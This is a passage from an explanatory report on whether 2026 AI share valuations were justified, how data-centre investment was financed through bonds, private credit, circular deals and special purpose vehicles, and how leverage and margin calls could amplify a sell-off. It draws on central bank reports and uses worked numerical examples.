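The extra point is the reward for the risk of owning shares. If the index halved to 2,000, the CAPE would be 20, the earnings yield 5% and the excess yield 3.5 points. A low excess yield therefore means shares are expensive. The excess yield can also fall when share prices haven't moved. If the real bond yield rose from 1.5% to 2%, the excess yield would halve to 0.5 points.

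In July the Bank of England reported that the excess CAPE yield on the S&P 500 had edged down towards levels not seen since the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000. When the Bank excluded 30 companies that JP Morgan considers particularly affected by AI, the yield was less extreme but still around its lowest since 2007. Enthusiasm for AI therefore cannot fully explain high share prices, and other shares were not cheap enough to offer investors much protection if AI shares fell.

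*Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) gives a more recent CAPE of 40.3, using data up to 9 September, compared with a ten-year average of 32.6 and a reading of 44.2 in late 1999. A CAPE of 40.3 is equivalent to an earnings yield of just under 2.5%. Bond yields also rose after the Bank's July report, which would have reduced the excess yield further, except to the extent that the rise reflected higher expected inflation.

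Shares in 2026 were expensive compared with bonds, but much less so than at the height of the dot-com bubble. At the end of 1999, inflation-linked American government bonds paid around 4%, while the earnings yield on shares was only about 2.3%, so the excess yield was clearly negative. With a CAPE of 40.3, the real bond yield would have to be a little over 4% to make the excess yield as negative as it was then. If investors expected inflation of 2%, the ordinary ten-year yield would have to be above 6%.

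High readings are also a poor guide to timing. Leger finds that the CAPE has little power to predict returns over the next one to five years. It does better over longer periods, and Leger's model forecasts a return of 1.3% a year before inflation for the next 16 years, a total gain of about 23%. If inflation averaged 2%, an investor would end up with roughly a tenth less buying power than at the start. But this forecast rests on few independent observations, because Shiller's series begins in 1881 and covers only nine separate 16-year periods.

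Such a return can come from a crash followed by a recovery, or from many years in which profits catch up with prices. Only the crash would worry the Financial Policy Committee. The CAPE is therefore decent evidence that American shares were expensive, but rather weak evidence that they were about to fall sharply.

### Forward earnings

The forward price-to-earnings ratio divides today's price by the profit analysts expect over the next 12 months. In the example above, suppose profits have been growing quickly, so the companies now earn 160 a year and analysts expect 200 over the coming year. The CAPE is still 40, but the forward ratio is 20. The faster profits grow, the wider the gap between the two measures, because a ten-year average includes years when the companies were much smaller. Nvidia's average still includes years when it mainly sold graphics cards for video games.

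*All chips in!*, published by Bank of England staff in 2025, notes that measures such as the CAPE do not capture the high earnings growth that analysts project for many AI companies. But AI shares were also expensive relative to forward earnings. In early October 2025, the median AI company traded at 31 times its expected profit, compared with 19 times for the broader S&P 500. Investors were paying about 60% more for each dollar of next year's expected profit from an AI company.

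The forward ratio for the whole index fell during 2026. On 5 November it was 17.7, its lowest since November 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Forward P/E Falls to 17.7* (2026). The average was 19.8 over the previous five years, 19.1 over ten and 17.6 over fifteen. The ratio fell because earnings estimates had risen 34% since the start of the year, while share prices had risen 7%.

The Federal Reserve was less relaxed. According to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, the Fed's November stability report agreed that higher expected earnings had lowered the forward ratio over the past year, but found the ratio still above its historical median. This is probably because the Fed looks further back. The average tends to be lower over longer periods, and even the 15-year average was slightly below November's reading.

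The Fed also found that the extra return investors could expect from shares, compared with risk-free bonds, was near the bottom of its historical range. The forward ratio can still look ordinary because it takes no account of bonds. At 17.7 times expected profit, shares have an earnings yield of about 5.6%, which looks generous when government bonds pay 1% but much less so when they pay 4% or 5%. The Bank of England got a similar result in July. The extra return expected from shares was small by historical standards even when the Bank used analysts' profit forecasts for three years ahead rather than past profits.

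Over the past 25 years, analysts' forecasts for the S&P 500 a year ahead were too high by 5.9% on average, and too high in 16 of those years, according to figures from the data company FactSet reported in MarketWatch's *Analysts see record S&P 500 earnings next year* (2026). In early December analysts expected profits of $427.70 per share in 2027, up 16.5% from about $367 in 2026. If that forecast is too high by the average 5.9%, profits would grow by about 10%.

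### Half of the index

The AI companies' share of the S&P 500 rose from around a quarter in 2022 to around half by June 2026, which means their combined value roughly tripled relative to the rest of the index. The Bank chose the companies from the holdings of funds that invest in AI, and it used the index's June 2026 membership for earlier dates too. Funds tend to hold shares that have done well, so this method probably overstates the gains of a typical AI company of 2022. This bias doesn't affect the finding that the group made up about half of the index in 2026.

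The S&P 500 accounts for about half the value of the world's stock markets, so its AI companies make up around a quarter of the world total. Someone with £100 in a fund that tracks global shares would have about £25 in these companies, before counting Asian chipmakers such as Samsung and TSMC. British indices have much less direct exposure. In July the Bank expected OpenAI and Anthropic to sell shares to the public, which could increase the concentration further.

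Concentration also makes the forecasts behind valuation measures less reliable. Large indices are normally fairly easy to forecast because analysts' errors partly cancel out. They may be too optimistic about banks, for example, but too pessimistic about drug companies. Errors cancel out much less when half of an index by value depends on the same technology, and in many cases on the same five customers.

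### How a small change in growth moves the price

A share price depends on profits many years away, so a modest change in expected growth can change the price a lot. Suppose a company earns £1 per share this year and pays no dividends. Investors expect its profits to grow by 20% a year for ten years, after which they think the shares will trade at 15 times profit.

After ten years of 20% growth, the company earns £6.19 per share. At 15 times profit, each share is worth £92.88. Investors want a return of 10% a year for waiting ten years and taking the risk, so they divide £92.88 by 1.10 ten times, which gives a price today of £35.81. This is almost 30 times next year's expected profit of £1.20, close to the multiple investors were paying for the median AI share in October 2025.

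The table shows what happens to the price if investors change one expectation and leave the others alone.

| What investors now expect | Price today | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% growth for ten years | £35.81 | – |
| 17% growth | £27.80 | 22% |
| 16% growth | £25.51 | 29% |
| 13% growth | £19.63 | 45% |
| 20% growth, but starting two years late | £29.59 | 17% |
| 20% growth, but investors want an 11% return | £32.71 | 9% |

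Cutting expected growth from 20% to 17% lowers the price by more than a fifth but next year's profit by only 3p. An investor who watched only the coming year's forecasts would see almost no reason for the fall. This may help explain why chip shares lost about 29% in July while memory prices were still rising and TSMC was raising its forecasts.

At 13% growth the company still more than triples its profits in ten years, but its shareholders lose 45%. Shares can therefore fall that far without AI failing. The example exaggerates in one respect, because it assumes that investors change their forecasts for all ten years at once. A single bad quarter might change their forecasts for only the next year or two.

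Expectations changed a great deal in the autumn. Morningstar reports that companies in the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index with many technology shares, lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, although prices then partly recovered. The Bank of England wrote that month that uncertainty over the pace of data-centre development, and over how much AI investment would turn into earnings, had contributed to volatile prices.

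### Will companies build enough capacity?

According to the Bank's July report, the earnings forecasts depend on companies successfully building data centres, customers adopting AI, and investors continuing to provide funding.

Data centres need chips, networking equipment, cooling systems, and a lot of electricity and water. Much of the chip supply chain is in East Asia, and a few highly specialised companies often dominate production. A war, an earthquake or an export ban could therefore delay construction around the world, and so could a shortage of connections to the power grid.

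Spending plans have grown fast. In December 2025 analysts expected the five hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion on capital projects in 2028. By July 2026 they expected more than $1 trillion. The Fed thought in November that the pace of investment might soon exceed that of the 1990s telecoms boom. But planned spending is only a rough guide to capacity, particularly when component prices are rising. If memory costs 25% more, a company can spend 25% more on it and install no extra memory.

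Shortages also help some AI companies while hurting others. A chipmaker can charge more when chips are scarce, but a cloud provider waiting for those chips has less computing power to sell. If builders overcome the bottlenecks, chipmakers may lose some of the profit margins that investors now expect them to keep. Some of the high share prices therefore depend on conflicting assumptions about how much capacity companies will build.

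### Will customers adopt AI and pay for it?

There is strong evidence that AI is capable. The Bank cites METR, a research organisation that measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. In 2020 the best models could complete software tasks that took a person a few seconds. By mid-2026 they succeeded in about half of their attempts at tasks that would take a person 16 hours. This was faster progress than earlier trends implied.

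AI companies only profit from more capable models if customers pay more for them than they cost to run. Longer tasks require the models to process more text, which raises the cost of each job and might make some uses too expensive. Businesses may also wait to use AI until they trust the results. The Bank points out that AI could therefore be able to do a job some time before anyone earns much from it. *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, in remarks published on 9 November, named late profits as a danger, along with markets overvaluing the returns and a loss of public trust. In the example above, a two-year delay cost shareholders 17%, even though all the profits eventually arrived.

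Alphabet's 82% rise in quarterly cloud revenue shows that demand for computing power was growing very quickly in 2026. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary businesses gain from AI, because AI developers are also large buyers of computing power and can pay for it with investors' money.

Companies that sell software to ordinary businesses had a harder year. Adobe has added AI tools to its design programs, but by early December its shares had fallen 38% in 2026. Oppenheimer analyst Brian Schwartz found its products encouraging but thought investors might need clearer evidence that customers' use of them could increase revenue. Salesforce, another large software company, had just alarmed investors with a weak growth forecast.

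One explanation is that customers like AI features but won't pay much extra for them. Another is that they are adopting AI so eagerly that they need less traditional software. The second would benefit AI developers, but it would add less to the profits of the S&P 500 as a whole, because some of their new revenue would come at the expense of other companies in the index.

Even wide adoption of AI would not guarantee high profits for every supplier. MarketWatch reports that Google, which designs some of its own AI chips with Broadcom, had brought in the Taiwanese company MediaTek as a second partner. Analysts were trying to work out how much of the business Broadcom would keep. Google may buy as many chips as before while its suppliers earn less on each. This is an example of Bailey's point that not every company can win, which the Bank's July list of assumptions does not include.

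### Will the money keep flowing?

The Fed found in November that credit spreads on the bonds of financially strong companies had changed little since its previous report and were below their long-run median. Spreads on riskier bonds had widened slightly. Lenders would have demanded much more interest if they had expected AI companies to run into serious trouble.

But the companies' need for outside money was growing. The Bank estimated in November that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion, and said this financing could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell. Some of the revenue in the forecasts comes from circular deals, in which technology companies invest in AI developers that then buy the investors' products.

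This assumption therefore depends heavily on the previous one. If customers spend less than expected, investors are likely to become less willing to lend, which would slow construction and reduce chipmakers' sales. Because the three assumptions are likely to hold or fail together, multiplying their separate probabilities would underestimate the chance of both very good and very bad outcomes.

### Are the prices justified?

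People who think the market is not overpriced can point out that investors paid less for each dollar of expected profit as 2026 went on, whereas in a typical bubble they pay more and more. Yardeni Research, the firm of the economist Ed Yardeni, calculated that expected earnings rose 31% between the start of the year and 21 October, while the S&P 500 gained 13.3%. The forward ratio, which divides share prices by expected earnings, therefore fell by 13.5%, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Profit Forecasts Climb 31% as Valuation Multiple Falls* (2026). 24/7 Wall St. concludes that anyone who calls the market expensive is relying on outdated calculations.

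An ordinary forecasting error would not change the forward ratio much either. If analysts were too optimistic by the usual 5.9%, the true ratio in early November would have been 18.7 instead of 17.7, which is still below the ten-year average. The comparison with that average is also fairer than it seems, because analysts were usually too optimistic in earlier years as well, and the historical averages include those errors. Dismissing the January 2026 forecasts as too high would have been a mistake, since analysts later raised them by about a third.

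Some investors expect the ratio to rise again. Tom Lee of the research firm Fundstrat makes that case in *2027 OUTLOOK (Lee)* (2026) and expects the S&P 500 to end 2027 at 8,900. That is about 21 times the profit analysts expect for 2027, and in mid-November investors were already paying about 21 times the profit for 2026. Goldman Sachs expected the index to rise 14% to 8,700 within 12 months, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026).

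The main reply is that the profits may be temporarily high. Times of Oman's *S&P 500 earnings growth projected to slow to 11% in 2027* (2026) reports that Goldman itself expected growth in earnings per share to slow from 36% in 2026 to 11% in 2027 as the boost from AI investment peaks. Accounting rules explain part of that boost. When a hyperscaler buys chips, the chipmaker counts the whole sale as revenue immediately, but the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use them.

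Suppose a chipmaker sells $100 billion of chips that cost it $30 billion to make, and the buyer spreads the cost over five years. In the first year the chipmaker reports a profit of $70 billion and the buyer records a cost of $20 billion, so their combined profits rise by $50 billion. In each of the next four years the purchase lowers their combined profits by $20 billion, unless the buyer earns money by using the chips or places another large order. This accounting is proper, but while spending is rising, the whole index's profits look higher than they would if spending stayed level, and so the forward ratio looks lower.

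During an investment boom, a low forward price-to-earnings ratio is weaker evidence than usual that shares are reasonably priced. The Bank and the optimists disagree mainly about whether the profits will last. In its July report, the Bank accepts that strong earnings forecasts support AI share prices but calls those forecasts highly uncertain. The European Central Bank also named high AI valuations as a risk on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026).

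The hyperscalers' results for 2027 should help to show whether AI shares are overpriced. By then the companies will be recording much more of the cost of the chips they bought in 2025 and 2026. If revenue from AI customers grows faster than those costs, the profits of 2026 will look sustainable, and the shares will have been reasonably priced or even cheap. If it doesn't, the hyperscalers will have a strong reason to order fewer chips, which would soon reduce the chipmakers' profits.

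## How is the AI build-out paid for, and whom does that expose?

Large technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly from their profits. In 2025 their investment plans outgrew the cash they were generating, and in 2026 they and many weaker companies borrowed very large sums. If AI seriously disappointed, bondholders, insurers, credit funds and banks would now be hurt as well as shareholders. Financially strong companies have issued most of the debt, which limits the danger, but they have also promised to support some of the weaker borrowers.

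### Why debt matters more than share prices

Suppose a company spends £100 million on data centres, and weak demand for AI then cuts their value to £60 million. If shareholders put up all the money, they bear the whole £40 million loss. If they put up £20 million and the company borrowed the other £80 million, the shareholders lose everything and the lenders lose £20 million. The total loss is the same, but lenders often owe money themselves. A bank still has to repay its depositors in full, and an insurer still has to pay its policyholders. A bank that has lost money may also lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

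Share prices can fall without hurting lenders. If the data centres had lost only £15 million in value, the shareholders would have lost three-quarters of their money, but the lenders would have lost nothing.

Bank of England staff applied this reasoning to AI in October 2025, in the post *All chips in!*. Until that year the boom had mostly involved shares, so they thought a crash would not necessarily severely damage the financial system. They expected the danger to grow if companies borrowed as much as forecasters predicted. They also noted that share investors can have large hidden debts. Archegos, a private investment firm, had made leveraged bets on technology shares and collapsed in March 2021 when it could not meet margin calls, leaving several banks with heavy losses.

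### From company cash to borrowed money

The October post cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI infrastructure would cost $2.9 trillion between 2025 and 2028. About half, $1.5 trillion, would have to come from outside investors and lenders, including $800 billion from private credit. By December the Bank of England was citing industry estimates of more than $5 trillion over five years, with about half again coming from outside, mostly as debt. Spending plans kept growing, and by July analysts' forecast of the hyperscalers' capital spending in 2028 had passed $1 trillion.

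Meanwhile, the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the money left after a company has paid its running costs and investment bills, was falling, and analysts expected it to fall further. In a bad year for the bond market, a company without plenty of free cash has to pay whatever interest lenders ask or build less.

Companies can also sell new shares, which they never have to repay. Alphabet raised just under $85 billion this way in the second quarter of 2026. But Morgan Stanley expected debt to supply more than half of the outside money for data centres between 2026 and 2028.

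The hyperscalers' bond issuance has grown from $121 billion in 2025 (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI's hyperscalers are part of why your borrowing costs are rising*) to over $305 billion in 2026, on the Bank's November estimate. The Federal Reserve counts a wider group of borrowers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). On its figures, companies issued $130 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2023 and more than $680 billion in 2026 by October.

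Rating agencies grade borrowers on how likely they are to repay. Investors call the safer bonds "investment grade" and the rest "high yield", because lenders want more interest on them. AI companies have become much more important in both bond markets, and in private credit.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers in US investment-grade debt | 3% of outstanding debt, end of 2025 | over 15% of new debt, 2026 to early May | Bank of England |
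| AI companies in US high-yield debt | 1% of outstanding debt, end of 2025 | 41% of new debt excluding refinancing, first half of 2026 | Bank of England |
| Share of private credit financing AI (OECD estimate) | 9%, 2024 | 34%, 2025 | Bank of England |
| Advanced computing in new investment-grade debt of non-financial companies | under 6%, 2023 | about 31%, 2026 | Lichtenberg |

A borrower's share of new debt can be much higher than its share of all the debt investors hold. Suppose investors hold $100 of bonds, including $3 from hyperscalers. Over a year, other companies repay $15, and investors buy $20 of new bonds, including $3 from hyperscalers. Hyperscalers account for 15% of the year's sales, but their share of the total rises only from 3% to just under 6% ($6 of $105). This is why the Committee could judge in July that the small stock of AI debt had helped to contain the immediate risk,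 while also warning that risks were building quickly.

Estimates of the share of bond issuance also depend on what is counted. Morningstar reports that the Bank estimated in November that the hyperscalers would account for only about 8% of investment-grade issuance in 2026, well below the Fed's 31%. The Bank compared a few companies with global issuance, while the Fed counted more borrowers and excluded banks and other financial companies from the total.

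The Bank found that AI companies, including chipmakers and data-centre operators as well as hyperscalers, were issuing more bonds than the British government. It expected their financing needs to increase again in 2027. Ordinary bond investors will find this debt hard to avoid. JP Morgan expected technology to overtake American banks as the largest sector in the dollar investment-grade market by the end of 2026, so a fund that tracks the whole market will hold more AI debt whatever its managers think of the sector's prospects. Credit analysts now separate AI-linked debt from other debt when they study new bonds, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*.

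### Circular financing

In November the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a simple circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on computing power from a cloud provider. The cloud provider then uses $6 billion of it to buy chips from the chipmaker. The chipmaker can now report $6 billion of sales and a $10 billion stake in a fast-growing company, although no household or ordinary business has yet paid for any AI.

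Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips. Some of the investors' money could therefore come back to them as revenue. But the commitment was twice the maximum combined investment, so Anthropic would have to get at least half of the money from its customers or other investors.

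Sellers have long helped customers to pay. Carmakers lend to drivers, for example, and the arrangement works if the driver has a job. Circular deals are also sound if AI developers eventually earn enough from their own customers. Until then, the deals make chip sales a less reliable sign of demand and expose one company to the same failure in several ways. If the developer in the example collapses, the chipmaker loses its $10 billion stake and may also lose $6 billion of sales.

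The chipmaker may also have given a guarantee. The Fed found that makers of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, often guarantee the resale value of chips that customers use as security for loans, 樊 reports. If the chipmaker promised a lender that a customer's chips would fetch at least $4 billion, and they fetch $1 billion after the collapse, it owes the lender the $3 billion difference. The Fed concluded that GPU designers and hyperscalers might be far more exposed to a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

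### Off-balance-sheet vehicles

A special purpose vehicle is a company set up to own a particular project. A hyperscaler that wants a data centre can sign a long lease with such a vehicle before construction starts. The vehicle borrows against the promised rent and pays a developer to build the centre. Once the centre opens, the hyperscaler pays rent, and the vehicle uses most of it to repay its lenders. The loan is the vehicle's debt, so it does not appear as debt on the hyperscaler's balance sheet, even though the lenders depend on the hyperscaler's rent for repayment.

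Meta used a version of this for Hyperion, a very large data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 it announced a joint venture in which funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% and Meta 20%. The venture would pay for about $27 billion of buildings and long-lived equipment. Meta's lease initially lasts only four years, with options to extend, which would normally worry longer-term lenders, so Meta also guaranteed the value of the site, up to a limit, for its first 16 years of operation.

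A financially strong company can also back another company's leases, as Google has promised to do for Anthropic at a data centre in Kentucky (Brinsa, 2026). This makes the project safer for lenders, because Google has a long record of large profits and Anthropic does not. In *Whoever Cosigns AI's Rent Will Own Its Slowdown*, Brinsa argues that the backer can also secure rights to the computing capacity.

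These promises have become larger than the companies' ordinary debts. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not yet started. It also found more than $2 trillion of resale-value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer must pay whether or not it uses the service. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the seven companies' balance-sheet debts to exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

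The Bank's $4 trillion estimate for the hyperscalers combines their existing debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) stresses that the estimate measures obligations rather than losses. A company that pays rent gets the use of a data centre in return, and it may never have to pay out on a guarantee.

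The Fed's figures also add up future payments without discounting them. A lease that costs $100 million a year for 15 years counts as $1.5 billion. At an interest rate of 6%, a company could cover all the payments with about $970 million today. Adding the undiscounted total to ordinary debt would be misleading, and the Fed warns that the two are not directly comparable.

The guarantees are still a weakness because hyperscalers would probably have to pay on them when their own AI revenue was weak. Payment would be triggered if data centres stood empty or AI developers could not afford their rent. Lenders may therefore be counting on the hyperscalers' help when it would be most expensive to give.

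### Long debt on short-lived chips

Most AI debt so far has paid for buildings and facilities, often through loans that last more than ten years. That suits insurers and other investors who want to make long-term loans. But chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, and JP Morgan estimates that AI companies may need over $2 trillion to buy chips in the next five years.

To illustrate the risk, suppose a company buys chips for $100 million, using $20 million of its own money and an $80 million loan. The chips lose value evenly and are worthless after five years. The table compares repaying the loan in equal instalments over ten years with repaying it over five.

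| End of year | Value of chips | Still owed on ten-year loan | Still owed on five-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $80m | $80m |
| 1 | $80m | $72m | $64m |
| 2 | $60m | $64m | $48m |
| 3 | $40m | $56m | $32m |
| 4 | $20m | $48m | $16m |
| 5 | $0 | $40m | $0 |

If the company fails after three years, the ten-year lender is owed $56 million but can sell the chips for only $40 million, so it loses $16 million. The five-year lender gets all its money back. Even if the company survives for five years, it still owes the ten-year lender $40 million on worthless chips and has to find money for new ones.

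The shorter loan is safer for the lender but harder for the borrower to afford. At 8% interest, the first year's payments are $22.4 million on the five-year loan and $14.4 million on the ten-year loan. The company can choose the shorter loan only if customers pay enough for its computing power from the start. Many lenders also prefer longer loans, which may make it hard to raise enough money for chips on suitable terms.

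Lenders' exposure depends heavily on how long chips last. If the chips in the example lost value evenly over eight years, they would be worth $62.5 million after three, and the ten-year lender would be fully covered. The Bank of England found mixed evidence on chip life in July. Shortages were keeping older chips in demand, which supports a longer life, but rapid improvements in new chips could shorten it. The problem is milder for buildings, though a data centre that cannot accommodate the latest chips may lose tenants.

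The resale value matters only if the borrower stops paying. But if demand for AI fell sharply, more data-centre companies would default, and their lenders would all be trying to sell used chips when few people wanted them. Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects the American government to end up bearing the risk of such loans, though this is one essayist's prediction and lenders would normally take the first losses.

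Companies are already borrowing large sums for chips. *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November SpaceX, which also develops AI, agreed a $32 billion debt deal to fund access to them. Some lenders have become nervous. Unsecured bonds due in 2031 from the data-centre operator CoreWeave recently traded at about 74 cents on the dollar, which gives a buyer a yield of around 18% if CoreWeave pays in full. Investors would accept a lower yield if they were confident of being repaid.

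### Who has lent the money?

Investors in the hyperscalers' own bonds are lending to some of the world's most profitable companies. These bonds suit pension funds, insurers and ordinary bond funds, which want steady payments over many years. Lending to the developers and vehicles that build data centres is riskier. Lichtenberg reports that high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt funds and business development companies hold the riskier parts of this debt. Business development companies are American investment funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses.

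Long-term debt suits life insurers because they often have to make payments decades later. An insurer generally needs less capital for a bond with a good credit rating, so a rating that is too generous leaves it with too little protection against losses. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) reports that in June American state insurance regulators were examining the credit risks of data-centre debt and whether its ratings were reliable.

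Some of the credit funds were under pressure for other reasons. The Fed reported in November that prices of business development companies had recently fallen, and that funds were still limiting how much investors could withdraw. A fund in this position can't easily lend more to a struggling borrower.

Large American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, though much of it is probably fairly safe. The total covers large technology companies, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit funds and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). It therefore combines loans with very different risks, such as a loan to Microsoft and a loan to a half-built data centre.

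Banks are trying to reduce some of these exposures. Faisal says Citi and JPMorgan have reportedly offered portfolios of AI-related loans to other investors, and that the Spanish bank BBVA is considering a deal to transfer the risk on about €500 million of data-centre loans. Such deals make the banks safer if the buyers can bear the losses, but they help much less if the buyers borrow the money from other banks.

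No public source gives a complete account of who would lose what. Gomes (2026) complained about this gap in August in *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom*, and the Fed's November report filled only part of it. The Fed estimated that more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to advanced computing was outstanding, but said private deals made the full total harder to measure. The terms of those deals matter as much as their size because they determine which lender gets paid first and whether a strong company has guaranteed the rent.

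The Bank warned in July that financial firms might struggle to identify all their direct and indirect exposures to AI. Barr argued that such uncertainty can make a sell-off worse, because investors who cannot tell which institutions are in trouble may avoid all of them.

### How one default could reach several lenders

An invented default shows what the Committee's worry about interconnected vulnerabilities means in the case of AI debt.

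A special purpose vehicle spends $1 billion on a data centre. Insurers lend it $600 million and have the first claim on the building and equipment. A private credit fund lends $300 million and gets paid only after the insurers. The developer puts in the last $100 million. An AI company rents the whole centre, runs out of money and stops paying. The vehicle defaults, and its lenders sell the centre for $500 million. The insurers lose $100 million, while the credit fund and the developer lose everything they put in.

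The credit fund held $1 billion of loans and had borrowed $400 million from a bank. After losing $300 million, it has $700 million of loans, so its debt has risen from 40% of its assets to 57%, above the bank's limit of 50%. To get back within the limit, the fund sells $100 million of its other loans and uses the money to repay part of its debt. Some of those loans are to manufacturers that have never used the data centre, and these companies may find it harder to borrow from the fund again.

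The fund's investors have lost half of their $600 million, and some ask for their money back. One of them, an insurer, also lent directly to the data centre, so it loses money on both investments. The same bank has also lent to the electricity company that built a power line to the site, and that company has now lost its main customer there. The credit fund and the electricity company both depended on the same tenant, though the bank may have treated them as unrelated risks.

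The original $500 million loss doesn't grow along this chain, but the lenders share it in ways that some of them did not expect. The fund's response also affects companies that had no part in the deal. A large financial system could easily absorb this one default. The danger is that many similar defaults happen at once, which is plausible if a few AI companies rent space in many data centres.

If a hyperscaler had guaranteed the rent, the lenders would lose nothing and the chain would never start. The hyperscaler would bear the cost instead, and it is usually much better able to do so. But if it had to honour many such guarantees, it would have less cash for new data centres, and its chip suppliers would lose orders.

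### Can the borrowers afford it?

The best reason for calm is the financial strength of the main borrowers. Most of the hyperscalers have low debt relative to their size and credit ratings of AA- or above, which puts them in the top four grades. Their existing businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, would keep earning money even if AI disappointed. The Fed found that their strong cash flow had reduced their need to borrow, at least until 2026. It also reported that total American business debt was still falling slowly relative to the size of the economy, although it remained high by historical standards.

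Investors have readily bought the new bonds. Barclays expected the hyperscalers to raise $240 billion in the investment-grade market in 2026, compared with the $150 billion to $170 billion of senior debt that the six largest American banks typically issue in a year, yet credit spreads in that market were still low in July. Lenders have become more careful about weaker companies, but this looks more like sensible caution than a general loss of confidence. In November the Bank reported wider spreads for lower-rated AI borrowers, and some private credit funds were becoming more selective about data-centre deals.

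The hyperscalers' credit ratings are less reassuring about the whole chain of borrowers, because many data-centre companies are much weaker borrowers. Strong demand for bonds can also disappear quickly, so companies that could borrow on good terms in 2026 may not be able to refinance those debts on similar terms if AI revenue falls.

Heavy AI borrowing could hurt other companies even if every AI borrower repays in full, an effect economists call crowding out. If investors have £100 million to lend and AI companies take £30 million more of it than before, others must borrow less or offer higher interest to attract new savings. In July the Bank of England found little evidence of this. Companies were issuing about as many investment-grade bonds in pounds and euros as in previous years, and terms for other borrowers did not seem to have worsened.

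By the autumn, central bankers were more concerned about the cost of borrowing. Kevin Warsh, the Fed chair, said in September that "the competition for capital is real", and Roytburg reports that Warsh saw its effects in US government bond yields. The Bank of England wrote in November that demand for capital from AI investment might be helping to raise real interest rates worldwide. This would be a mild form of crowding out, in which other borrowers can still get loans but pay more for them. The effect is hard to measure because expensive energy was also pushing interest rates up at the time.

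## Why could a second fall be sharper than July's?

Investors, like AI companies, have borrowed to bet on AI. Hedge funds buy AI shares with loans from banks, and many small investors own funds that use borrowed money. When prices fall, these buyers may have to sell, whatever they think the shares are worth. In the Record of the Committee's June meeting, the Bank of England said that index concentration, momentum-driven positions and increasing leverage would amplify a fall in AI shares. A second fall could therefore be sharper than July's even if the news that set it off were no worse.

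### Hedge funds and margin calls

Hedge funds borrow mainly from their prime brokers. The broker holds the fund's shares as security and requires the fund's own money to cover a minimum part of their value. If a fall in share prices takes the fund below that minimum, the broker makes a margin call, and the fund has to add cash or sell shares to repay part of the loan.

Suppose hedge funds own $100 billion of chip shares, bought with $40 billion of their own money and $60 billion of loans, and their lenders require the funds' equity to be at least 40% of the shares' value. Bad news then takes 10% off the price. The shares are now worth $90 billion and the debt is still $60 billion, so the funds' equity is $30 billion, or a third of the total. At the 40% minimum, $30 billion supports only $75 billion of shares, so the funds have to sell $15 billion worth. Those sales lower the price again,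 which leads to more margin calls.

How far prices fall depends on who is willing to buy. The table compares a market where each $10 billion of sales lowers the price by 1% with one where it lowers the price by 5%.

| Stage | Total fall, many buyers | Total fall, few buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | 10% | 10% |
| After the first forced sales | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| After the second | 11.5% | 20.3% |
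| When the selling stops | 11.5% | 22.8% |
| Total forced sales | $17 billion | $30 billion |

The funds start with the same debt in both cases, but when buyers are scarce, forced selling more than doubles the original fall. Brokers can make this worse by raising the minimum. If they asked for 50% after the first 10% fall, the funds would immediately have to sell $30 billion of shares instead of $15 billion. Valentina Bruno, a finance professor at American University, warned that leverage can look manageable and then turn dangerous "overnight" (Peck, 2026, *IMF paper warns of hedge fund risks*).

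Hedge funds were borrowing heavily before July. The Bank of England reported that their equity prime brokerage balances had grown by around 40% worldwide in a year, reaching a record. Its market intelligence also suggested that funds had concentrated their positions in sectors such as semiconductors.

Part of the 40% increase in borrowing probably reflects higher share prices. Chip shares had roughly doubled since January, and when a fund's shares double in value, its borrowing also doubles if it keeps the same proportion of debt. The 40% figure therefore doesn't mean that the typical fund had become 40% more indebted relative to its own money. The increase is still worrying because the forced sales in the example depend on the dollar size of the positions as well as the proportion of debt.

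The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world financial system, studied more than 25,000 hedge funds for a chapter it published in October. Peck calculates from its data that borrowing funded $7.7 trillion of their nearly $13 trillion of assets. The other 39% or so was the funds' own money, close to the 40% in the example. But the average includes bond funds, which usually borrow more than funds that buy shares.

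The IMF also found that hedge funds increasingly own the same shares, and that the overlap among the biggest funds has grown since 2022. Shares that more hedge funds own are more volatile in a sell-off. Funds all selling at once could explain this, but hedge funds may also be drawn to shares that were already volatile.

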